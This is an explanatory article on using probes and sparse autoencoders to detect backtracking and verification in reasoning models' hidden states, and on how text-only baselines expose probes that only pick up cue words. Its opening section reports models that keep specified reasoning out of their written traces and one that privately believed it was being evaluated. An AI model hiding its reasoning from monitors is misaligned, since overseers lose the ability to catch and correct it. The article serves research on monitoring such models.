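# Detecting reasoning behaviors from a language model's hidden states

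## Hidden states, written reasoning and behavior labels

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a trace. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made such models common in 2024 and 2025. Their traces contain behaviors that look human, such as dropping one approach to try another (backtracking), expressing doubt, and rechecking an earlier result (verification). Researchers mostly measure how often a model does these things by counting them in the text.

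Another way is to look for the same behaviors in the model's hidden states, also called activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while it writes. Hidden states might show whether a model that writes "let me check" is actually checking anything, which the text alone doesn't establish. A detector's success might also be misleading, because a detector that reads hidden states can succeed by picking up only the phrase.

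### Why researchers want to look inside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes the usual way to monitor an AI agent, in which a second frontier model reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text where it plans them. An agent is monitorable to the extent that such monitors can catch its misbehavior. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

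One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping a specified piece of reasoning out of the trace when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

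OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. It reports that better next-word prediction in the base model goes with better unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what its trace contains, though it treats both as imperfect proxies. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that methods that inspect activations directly become more urgent for Anthropic as more of a model's thinking happens without appearing in words.

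In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into English and applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The system found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but never wrote this. The result is encouraging for the general idea of reading hidden states, but it isn't evidence that anyone can detect backtracking or verification in the same way, which is a separate and somewhat trickier problem.

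### How a model writes a trace

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vector up through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms what has arrived. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

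new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum is the residual stream. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of its residual stream after that layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. This process repeats for every token in the trace.

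The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a thousand-token trace yields about 131 million numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call raw lists of this kind "opaque to a human reader".

A language model's hidden state at one token serves largely to determine the next. If the model is about to write "Wait", the upper layers at the preceding full stop must already make "Wait" likely, so a detector at that spot can find the word before the model writes it. This is imminent emission, and it is easy to mistake for evidence of a plan.

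The other feature is that information moves only upward through the model's layers. Later tokens can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones through attention, but each layer uses only what the layer below it produced. A result that forms near the top can therefore get back to the bottom only as a written token. This makes the trace part of the computation rather than just a commentary on it. The trace may still be incomplete, since the model can leave out whatever it can work out within the passes up through the layers.

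### One short trace and three questions about it

Suppose the problem is to solve x + 5 = 17, and a model writes:

"So x = 12. Wait, let me check. 12 + 5 = 17, yes."

Are the words of checking there? Obviously they are, and the text alone is enough to establish it.

The text is much less help in determining whether the model computes a check. The network may add 12 and 5, get 17, and compare this with the 17 in the problem. Or it may copy the 17 from the problem, because that number tends to come next in passages like this, and then write "yes" because "yes" tends to follow. Both processes produce the same text. One way to distinguish them is to edit the trace to read "So x = 13. Wait, let me check. 13 + 5 =" and let the model continue. A model that adds should write 18 and detect the mismatch, while a model that copies will write 17 and "yes".

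The model may actually do the addition in a check without it affecting the answer. The check has no effect if the model would have answered 12 with the check deleted, and would have kept a proposed answer of 13 even after the check failed.

Hidden states, written reasoning and behavior labels can disagree in any combination. A model can even check a result without writing anything about it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the reverse, in which a model writes about checking without doing it. The study trained models of different sizes on the same long mathematical traces. On one number theory problem, the 1.7-billion-parameter model found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times without progress until it ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model worked through each candidate,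 confirmed the result by a second route and answered correctly. This is only one problem, and the judgment that the small model was only imitating verification comes from reading its output, without examining its hidden states.

### Where behavior labels come from

To study a behavior across thousands of traces, researchers need a label for each stretch of text. The easiest way to get labels is with a keyword list. Ren and colleagues used one in which "wait", "actually", "mistake" and "try again" count as backtracking, while "check", "verify" and "make sure" count as self-verification. With this list, "Wait, let me check" in the invented trace counts as both backtracking and self-verification, although the model abandons nothing.

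Such counts are crude but carry some information. Ren and colleagues followed their 14-billion-parameter model through training and found that verification words were more frequent in correct than in incorrect solutions to coding problems at eight of the nine checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, the rates were 6.7 per thousand tokens in correct solutions and 4.0 in incorrect ones. This correlation could arise because the model really checks its work, or because it tends to end its solutions to easier problems with a confident "let me verify".

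Language-model judges are now more common. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to divide a trace into pieces and label them, using six labels with one-line definitions. Backtracking, for instance, means that the model "decides to change its approach". None of the labels is for verifying a result, so the sum in the invented trace would have to go under deduction or example testing.

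The sample from Venhoff and colleagues shows how much the labels depend on the judge's interpretation. One trace concerns a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. One sentence proposes a city without residential buildings and rejects it as a poor fit, and GPT-4o labeled it example testing. The next sentence begins "Wait, perhaps" and offers a new reading, and GPT-4o labeled it backtracking. One could argue that the model had already abandoned the idea in the first sentence, which has no "Wait" to mark it. In another trace, GPT-4o labeled the words "Hmm, let's see" as uncertainty. They may express uncertainty, but people also say them when starting on a problem. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure produced some false positives and false negatives.

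Judges are usually tested against human annotators. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports such a test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which looked for backtracking using a prompt that contained descriptions of the behavior and cue words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". Two people labelled a sample of 60 traces. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The people and the judge agreed fairly well on whether a trace contained any backtracking (kappa 0.712). Kappa fell to 0.234 for the exact number of backtracks, and to 0.145 on the law-school logic puzzles.

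Part of the trouble is that there is no clear way to count backtracks. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether a model that proposes four approaches in a row has backtracked four times, once, or not at all. The two annotators ranked the traces they shared in much the same order (a correlation of 0.91), so people can agree on which trace backtracks more without agreeing on a count. Three Gemini models used as judges also largely agreed on which of 12 reasoning models backtrack most. They agreed less on whether a particular mathematics trace backtracks at all, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.60 between each judge and the other two.

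This may be good enough for ranking models, since averaging cancels out many errors. But detectors that read hidden states need labels that mark the sentence, or even the token, where the behavior begins. If two labellers disagree about how many backtracks a trace contains, they cannot agree about where all of them are.

### Reading and changing hidden states

The simplest detector is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state h, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a probability:

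p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples with the label and low for the others. For example, if hidden states had just two numbers, with "checking" sentences near (3, 1) and the rest near (1, 1), a probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −4 would give the first group a probability of about 0.88 and the second about 0.12. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses at random.

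A difference of means skips the training. It is the average hidden state of the examples with the behavior minus the average of those without it:

u = mean of h over D₊ − mean of h over D₋

In the toy case, u = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), which points in the same direction that the probe found. On real data the two directions can differ, because a probe's direction also depends on how the examples vary around their averages. Venhoff and colleagues computed u with a common shortcut, in which D₋ is the whole dataset instead of only the examples without the behavior. If both averages are taken over the same kind of tokens, this shortens u but doesn't change its direction.

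The choice of tokens usually gets too little attention. Venhoff and colleagues averaged hidden states over each labelled stretch and the token just before it, up to ten tokens, to capture both the decision to switch and the switch itself. But if many backtracking passages open with "Wait", the average includes the hidden states at that word, and the vector will partly represent the word as well as whatever it captures of the behavior.

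Once there is a direction, researchers can do more than read it. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the hidden state while the model is generating:

h′ = h + αu

A positive α should bring on the behavior, and a negative one should suppress it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained without behavior labels. It learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Because only a few features are active at a time, a researcher can collect the passages where one of them is active and try to say what they have in common. Venhoff and colleagues cite Hazra and colleagues, who trained SAEs on the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and found features associated with backtracking. Someone still has to read the passages and decide that "backtracking" is the right label.

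Random errors in a probe's training labels mostly add noise and lower its score, but systematic errors are worse because they can inflate it. If a judge labels every sentence containing "Wait" as backtracking, a probe that detects only that word will score very well, even on new traces labelled by the same judge. A sensible first check for lexical confounds like this is a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words but not the hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score doesn't show that the hidden states add any information beyond the text.

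### Decoded is not the same as used

If a probe passes that test, the behavior can be decoded from the hidden state, but the model may not use that information. Hidden states hold many facts about the text so far, and later layers may ignore most of them. A flexible enough probe can even fit arbitrary labels, a problem that researchers address with control tasks.

Showing that a model uses information in its hidden states requires intervening on those states. In the example, one could find the direction that appears to encode "12 passes the check", erase it from the hidden states, and see whether the model still writes "yes" and still answers 12. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using that direction, or it may also hold the same information somewhere else. Adding a vector to the hidden states gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because a large enough vector can force the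 network into states that it never reaches by itself, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works.

### When a signal confirms, contradicts or predicts a label

An internal signal *confirms* a text label when it appears at the passages with that label, is absent elsewhere, and contains information about the behavior that isn't already in the words. Without the last condition, a detector for the phrase "let me check" would confirm every label that a keyword list assigns to that phrase.

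A hidden-state signal *contradicts* a label when the trace has the wording of a check but the signal for checking is missing, or when the signal is present but the text shows no check. If a probe was trained on the labels, any disagreement with them counts as the probe's error, and usually is one. The signal therefore needs support from other evidence, such as the tampering test with x = 13 or the correctness of answers.

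A hidden-state signal *predicts* a label only if it appears before the words the label is based on and does better than a forecast from the text so far. How early it appears also matters. At the full stop after "So x = 12", the signal could reflect only that the model is about to write "Wait". A signal that appeared while the model was still calculating the 12 would be harder to explain this way, though a text-only baseline might still match it if, for example, long calculations tend to end in a check.

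### Telling a strategy from a way of phrasing

A model might learn to verify its work, or it might only learn to write phrases like "Wait, let me check" at intervals, as in its training data. Three tests help determine which of the two a signal reflects.

A signal for verification should survive paraphrase. It should be present in "Put it back into the equation: 12 + 5 = 17, as required," which performs the same check with none of the usual words. It should be absent when those words are used for something else, as in "Wait for the bus, then check the timetable." Altering the signal should also alter the behavior. If the signal is suppressed, the model should miss planted errors like x = 13 that it would otherwise have caught.

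A vector can easily pass that last test even if it represents only a word. Steering a model toward the word "Wait" makes it write "Wait" more often, and the model may then actually reconsider, because everything it writes becomes input for what follows. What experimenters measure after steering therefore matters. An increase in errors caught is good evidence that the vector represents a strategy, while an increase in sentences that a judge labels as backtracking could be only a change in phrasing.

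Ren and colleagues compared how well their large and small models predicted each token of 11 long training traces. The large model's advantage was concentrated in words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check". The small model had learned to produce such phrases, since it announced dozens of checks, but it was much worse than the large model at predicting where they belong. Eleven traces is a small sample, and better prediction of a word isn't proof of the reasoning behind it. Still, the result suggests looking for strategy in when these words appear, what triggers them and what the model does next, more than in the words themselves.

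## Probes trained on labelled sentences, and what the words alone predict

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with text-only baselines in unusual detail. Its probes are trained to detect steps such as recalling a formula or doing a sum. These steps are easier to label than backtracking or verification, so the study is useful here mainly as a test of the method.

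### Eight operations in three models

Jeong and colleagues gave mathematics problems and theorem-based questions to three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model without instruction tuning, so its traces are closer to ordinary worked solutions. They kept 500 to 700 correct responses for each model and dataset. GPT-5 then divided the traces into spans and labelled each by its function in the solution, using a scheme based on George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945).

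The main experiments cover eight of these functions, which the study calls reasoning operations. They are extraction (restating what the problem gives), direct mapping (turning a sentence into a formula), decomposition (splitting the problem into parts), recall (bringing in a known rule), deduction, algebraic manipulation, arithmetic computation and final answer.

Seven people, including three of the study's authors, checked a sample of 84 spans, with three people checking each span. At least two of the three agreed on 81 spans. GPT-5 matched the majority on 64 of the 84, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.715. That is far better than the agreement Roytburg and colleagues found on the number of backtracks in a trace, but the task was also easier because GPT-5 had already marked where each span began and ended, so the people only had to label it.

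### From a span to a score

For each span, the researchers took a window of at most 50 tokens, centred on the token where the model's prediction was least certain. They used either the hidden state at the middle of the window or the average of the hidden states across the window, and scaled this vector to length 1.

The next step was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the training examples vary most, regardless of their labels. It reduced each vector from thousands of numbers to 128. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then used the labels to find directions along which the groups are far apart and the examples within each group are close together. Eight groups allow at most seven such directions, so each span became a point z with seven coordinates.

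In this small space, the direction d_c for an operation c is the mean of the training spans labelled c minus the mean of all the others, scaled to length 1. A new span's score is z · d_c, where z is the span's vector in the same space. Jeong and colleagues computed an AUROC for each of the eight operations, and macro AUROC is their unweighted mean.

The researchers fitted every step only on training spans, at most 300 per operation, and tested on at most 60 others. LDA made little difference. Macro AUROC for Qwen3-8B was still 0.938 with PCA and class averages alone.

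### Position, words and hidden states

Some operations are easy to guess from their position in a trace, since extraction tends to come near the start and the final answer comes at the end. To measure how well position alone predicts the operation, Jeong and colleagues divided each trace into 50 equal intervals and trained a classifier using only the intervals each span occupied. It reached a macro AUROC of 0.718 for Qwen3-8B.

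The text-only baseline used counts of the words in the span, either raw (a "bag of words") or weighted to emphasize distinctive words (TF-IDF). The better version reached 0.849, while the hidden-state probe, using the average over the window, reached 0.937.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
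| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the probe on hidden states scores 0.437 above guessing and the word classifier scores 0.349 above it, so word counts alone achieve about four-fifths of the probe's gain over guessing. The probe's remaining advantage is still useful. Given one span with a certain label and one without it, the word classifier ranks the pair wrongly about 15% of the time, and the probe about 6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rates are closer, at about 15% and 10%.

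Decomposition is an exception. Models use such stock phrases when they break a problem into parts that the words alone predict this behavior slightly better than the hidden states do on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is more sensitive to false alarms when positives are rare.

### What the remaining gap could mean

The gap between 0.849 and 0.937 shows that the hidden states hold the operation in a form that a simple linear readout can extract, while word counts don't. The gap can't reflect information that the text lacks, because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text. A good enough reader must therefore be able to recover whatever a label records from the question and the trace.

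The two classifiers also had different inputs. The word counter received only the words inside the span, without their order, while a hidden state inside the span also carries information that attention has brought in from earlier text. In an Alignment Forum post introducing test tasks for trace analysis, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues warn that probes can have a similar unfair advantage when a task hides the start of a trace from text readers, because later hidden states contain a good deal of information about earlier words. A fairer baseline for Jeong and colleagues would have been a trained text model with access to the preceding context.

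Such a baseline might close much of the gap. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, but they predicted whether a trace would end in a correct answer. Their text baseline was a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. It used eleven features, including how often the trace contained verification and backtracking sentences. It scored 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one, while the probe scored 0.81 for both. They had decided in advance that a probe must win by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this one didn't. A logistic regression on the same features did worse than the gradient-boosted classifier, so a linear text classifier like the one Jeong and colleagues used can make the words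 look less informative than they are.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), surface features of the text predicted correctness barely better than chance (0.515) on a first set of questions, and hidden states added 0.243. That advantage mostly disappeared on a second set, where a baseline that also included features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. The hidden states still provided some signal for comparing two answers to the same question.

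Ivanova and colleagues compared probes and a TF-IDF classifier with GPT-5.2, which read the traces and judged them. On test data unlike the training data, every probe and the TF-IDF classifier beat every version of the GPT-5.2 reader on average, though the average covers only seven tasks. On one task, predicting whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning, GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, mostly because it nearly always predicted that the model would stop. The performance of a frontier model that hasn't been trained on the task is therefore not a safe upper limit on what can be predicted from the words, and a word-counting classifier trained on the right examples may do better.

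### Holding the words fixed

Jeong and colleagues ran several further tests to separate operations from vocabulary. One compared a span A with a span B, which used much the same words but had a different label, and a span C, which had the same label but different words. If a probe follows the operation rather than the vocabulary, it should score A more like C than B. The median result favoured C for all eight operations, but the evidence is weak for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic, whose confidence intervals included zero.

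Another test used spans that contained words typical of some other operation, which ought to mislead a probe that relies on cue words. Macro AUROC was still 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. But a span with misleading words may also contain the cue words for its own operation, so a probe that relies on cue words could still classify it correctly. A score for the word classifier on the same spans would have helped show how hard they were.

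A probe could identify arithmetic just by detecting digits, so Jeong and colleagues looked at 49 spans in which 50–75% of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols. The macro score was 0.917, but arithmetic scored lowest of the five operations in the sample, at 0.816. That figure is rough because only ten of the spans were arithmetic. Still, the probe scored 0.956 for arithmetic on the full test set, and the difference suggests that digits were helping it elsewhere.

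A span's position in the trace is easier to rule out as an explanation. When the researchers compared only spans from the same fifth of a trace, macro AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.973.

Common words such as "is", "of", "so" and "the" appear in every kind of span, so they can be used to test whether the probe detects more than token identity. In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, the hidden states at these words are mixed together whatever the operation. They separate by operation in the middle layers and mix again in the last layer. The probe is therefore not just detecting which token is present. It could still be detecting the neighbouring words, because attention may have added information about them to these hidden states by the middle layers.

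In the last test, an intervention, Jeong and colleagues reran the models on the same text but stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The score for the span's operation fell on average, and significantly for five of the eight operations. For comparison, they labelled passages of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* by discourse function (question, assertion and so on), trained the same kind of probe, and found no overall drop from the same masking. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Harry Potter probe averaged only 0.551 across layers, so its score had little room to fall.

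Still, the masking result is good evidence that the signal at the start of a span depends on what came just before it. It also confirms that the probe used context that the word counter did not have.

### Backtracking and verification

The eight operations don't include backtracking or verification. Backtracking isn't among GPT-5's 28 labels either. The labels closest to verification are strategy validation (checking that an approach or assumption was sound) and error detection. GPT-5 labelled 490 spans as strategy validation and 161 as error detection in Qwen3-8B's traces, but Jeong and colleagues report no probe for either. Rarity alone can't explain why they left out strategy validation for Qwen3-8B, since they included decomposition with only 285 spans. Strategy validation was much rarer in the other two models. They describe backtracking and verification as behaviors that may extend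 over several steps, whereas their method handles short local spans.

Verification is also hard to label. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compared labels from GPT-5 and three other models with human labels on 7,067 sentences. All four models tended to mistake "Verify" for "Implement", the label for carrying out a step, because a check can look like any other step. In the earlier example, only the preceding text makes "12 + 5 = 17" a check rather than an ordinary sum.

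Probes for these behaviors exist, but it is hard to find one with a text-only baseline for the same labels. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sorts the sentences of a trace into eight categories, including self-checking and "uncertainty management", which covers both backtracking and expressions of confusion. It reports that probes distinguish the categories with high accuracy. But sentences that express confusion are likely to contain words like "wait" and "hmm", and without a text-only baseline, the high accuracy could reflect little more than such words.

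*VERS* (2026) avoids part of this problem through its choice of label. One of its probes reads the hidden state just before a paragraph of doubt and predicts whether the doubt will be productive or redundant. Both classes are doubt, so a word like "Wait" helps much less to tell them apart. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.75, with all paragraphs from a question kept on the same side of the split. It would still be useful to know how well the text so far predicts the same thing, since productive doubts might cluster at certain points in a trace.

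A second *VERS* probe predicts at every paragraph break whether a productive doubt comes next. Its AUROC is 0.84, but a productive doubt follows only about 1 break in 200. *VERS* flags the top-scoring 10% of breaks, so roughly 19 flags in 20 must be false even if the probe catches every productive doubt.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) give an example of a label direction that seems to encode phrasing in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied sentences in which a model states an answer and could plausibly stop. When the model went on reasoning, its next word was something like "Wait" or "But" at least half the time. When it was about to stop, this happened no more than about 2% of the time. They computed a difference of means between the two situations and then applied the logit lens, which lists the vocabulary words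 a direction most promotes. The end of the direction associated with going on gave words such as "However" and "But", in English or Chinese.

A second direction comes from the confidence the model stated when prompted. In one model, Olmo 3 32B, this direction gave "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other. The first direction is good at separating stopping from continuing, but much of it may reflect the word the model is about to write (the problem of imminent emission).

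The best precedent for a test where the words can't help comes from a slightly different task. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap with the premises and 0.642 for a general-purpose text encoder.

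Some of the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped the roles, as in "Anna taught Ben" and "Ben taught Anna". The probe scored 0.915 on these conclusions, while a version given only the conclusion fell to 0.592. The model was asked to judge these arguments, so the results are not direct evidence about a model that checks its own work in a trace. But someone could build similar pairs for verification, using identical words that amount to a check in only one of two contexts.

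### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorizing which words go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this memorization.

Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be tag 7 and "ran" always tag 3. Knowledge of grammar is no use for predicting these tags, so a probe can only do well by memorizing the pairs. They then define

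selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both reach 97% accuracy on real parts of speech, but one gets 92% on the random tags and the other 70%. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and the second 27, so the second probe's accuracy is better evidence that the hidden states encode part of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that small multilayer networks with popular settings had very low selectivity, while linear probes did fairly well.

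Choosing a probe by accuracy alone tends to favour the more flexible ones, and this still matters for reasoning traces. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared several kinds of probe for predicting which steps matter, and a small multilayer network usually performed best.

A control task for backtracking could assign random labels to the opening words of sentences, so that "Wait" and "So" always count as positive and "But" and "Now" as negative. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it may have learned the real ones by memorizing opening words too. Jeong and colleagues instead shuffled the labels across spans and retrained the probe. Any probe should fail on shuffled labels, because they have no pattern that carries over to new spans. This check shows that the original result wasn't due to chance, but it doesn't measure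 how easily the probe could memorize words.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks because their labels, unlike real ones, don't depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is memorization and the task no longer resembles language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. They found this number more stable than accuracy when the probe's settings changed.

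Neither method replaces a text-only baseline. The word "Wait" regularly accompanies backtracking, and a simple linear probe can learn this link without memorizing much, so a probe could have high selectivity and still detect only the word.

### A checklist for a fair probe

These are the precautions that seem most important for a probe of backtracking or verification.

- Split the data by question, so that all traces for a problem fall on the same side. Otherwise the probe may recognize the problem. Subhnil and colleagues did this. Jeong and colleagues came close, with 14 of 608 questions on both sides for Qwen3-8B, which is probably too few to matter much.
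- Choose the layer without looking at the test data. A model has dozens of layers, and the best of dozens of test scores will be too high. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for a model's decision to step in or hold back, selects layers entirely within the training data. Jeong and colleagues' best-layer scores are more open to this objection than their averages over a wide band of middle layers.
- Train text baselines on the same labels and give them the same context as the probe. They should include at least one nonlinear classifier, and the researchers should decide beforehand how large a win counts.
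- Test position and length separately. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that longer traces are more likely to be near their end, so they balanced positive and negative examples within each 500-token range of length.
- Have people label part of the test set and report the probe's score on it, to catch a probe that has learned the judge's systematic errors.
- Draw positive and negative examples from the same source.

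Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three different benchmarks. A probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states distinguished the three types with 100% accuracy. When they removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the task's format.

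That conclusion goes too far. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the label, and the fall to chance was almost guaranteed. The study does show that a design like this can't distinguish a type of reasoning from the dataset it came from. Jeong and colleagues avoid the problem because all eight of their operations occur within the same traces.

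### What a successful probe can establish

A probe for verification that passed every item on the list would show that the hidden states contain information about verification that is easy to extract and that fair text baselines miss. It would not show that the model uses this information, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that this limit applies to linear probes in general. Jeong and colleagues call their analysis mainly diagnostic and leave steering with their directions to future work.

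They also took Qwen3-8B traces with wrong final answers and had GPT-5 mark the spans that contained a factual error, such as an incorrect sum or a misapplied theorem. The probes, trained only on correct traces, still identified the operation in those spans with a macro AUROC of 0.955, against 0.971 for error-free spans from the same traces. This suggests that the signal mostly reflects what kind of step the model is attempting, not whether the step succeeds. A probe for verification might have the same limit, responding almost as strongly to a check that misses a mistake as to one that finds it.

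## Sparse features tested by inserted words and paraphrases

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no behavior labels, so they should avoid the labelling errors that can mislead a probe. But an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and the usual ways of picking out the few that concern reasoning again rely on words like "wait".

### Features found near hesitant words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features of uncertainty, exploration and reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from R1. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on hidden states from layer 19. To build a reasoning vocabulary, they looked for words that were much more common in R1's traces than in reference solutions to the same problems. They dropped words that are frequent in books generally and chose ten from the rest, partly by hand.

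Their metric, ReasonScore, ranks features by their activity near these ten words:

ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all the features' averages. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one of them to 1 if it responds to all of them equally. For a feature that is equally active around five of the ten, H is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.70, and the first term shrinks by 22%. This would reduce the first term for a detector of the single word "wait", but not for a detector of hesitant vocabulary in general.

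Galichin and colleagues reviewed the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with each one and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four.

They further tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened the traces. The best MATH-500 score rose from 93.2% to 95.4%, but this gain overstates the improvement because they had chosen the features on the same benchmark. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems. That feature also made the traces slightly shorter, so longer deliberation can't explain its gain.

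A later experiment makes the steering results look less specific to reasoning. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, steered the same model with randomly chosen features and raised its MATH-500 score by 3.6 points. Features selected for depending on a wide context raised it by 4.6 points, and a representative ReasonScore feature did about as well. Steering with almost any feature therefore produced most of the improvement.

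Galichin and colleagues also checked when the features emerge. None of the 46 had a close match in an SAE trained on the base Llama model, and only 4% did after that SAE was trained further on reasoning text. Between 51% and 60% had one when the SAE was trained on both the reasoning model and reasoning text. This links the features to what the model learned from R1. But the model learned R1's phrasing at the same time as any strategies, so features of either kind could have emerged.

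### Features that raise or lower "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, instead chose features by their effect on the next word. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of the distilled Llama and its base version. A crosscoder is like an SAE but rebuilds the hidden states of two models from one shared set of features.

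They cut 620 traces just before the first "wait" and measured M, the total probability that the next token is some form of that word. A feature's contribution is

m = M − M with the feature set to zero

If removing a feature lowers the probability of "wait" from 0.30 to 0.22, the feature's contribution is 0.08. Testing every feature separately on every trace would take millions of runs, so they estimated the contributions from gradients. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most.

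The features that raised "wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "But". Amplifying them often produced strings like "WaitWait", and Troitskii and colleagues suspect that some of them do little except promote the word. The features that lowered "wait" were active where the model restarted, expressed uncertainty or concluded, and steering with some of them produced matching behavior. One made the model return to its original approach, and another made it repeat that it didn't know. These continuations all come from a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100.

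They also steered the model with each of four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, where the unsteered model had scored 81%. All four features lengthened the typical answer, by 21% to 45%, but the extra writing didn't reliably help the model solve problems. Accuracy was 84%, 81% and 79% with the three features that make "wait" less likely, and 61% with the one that makes it more likely.

### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

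A feature can pass all of these checks and still detect only a style of writing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this. The paper, also known as *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features*, first circulated in January 2026 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year.

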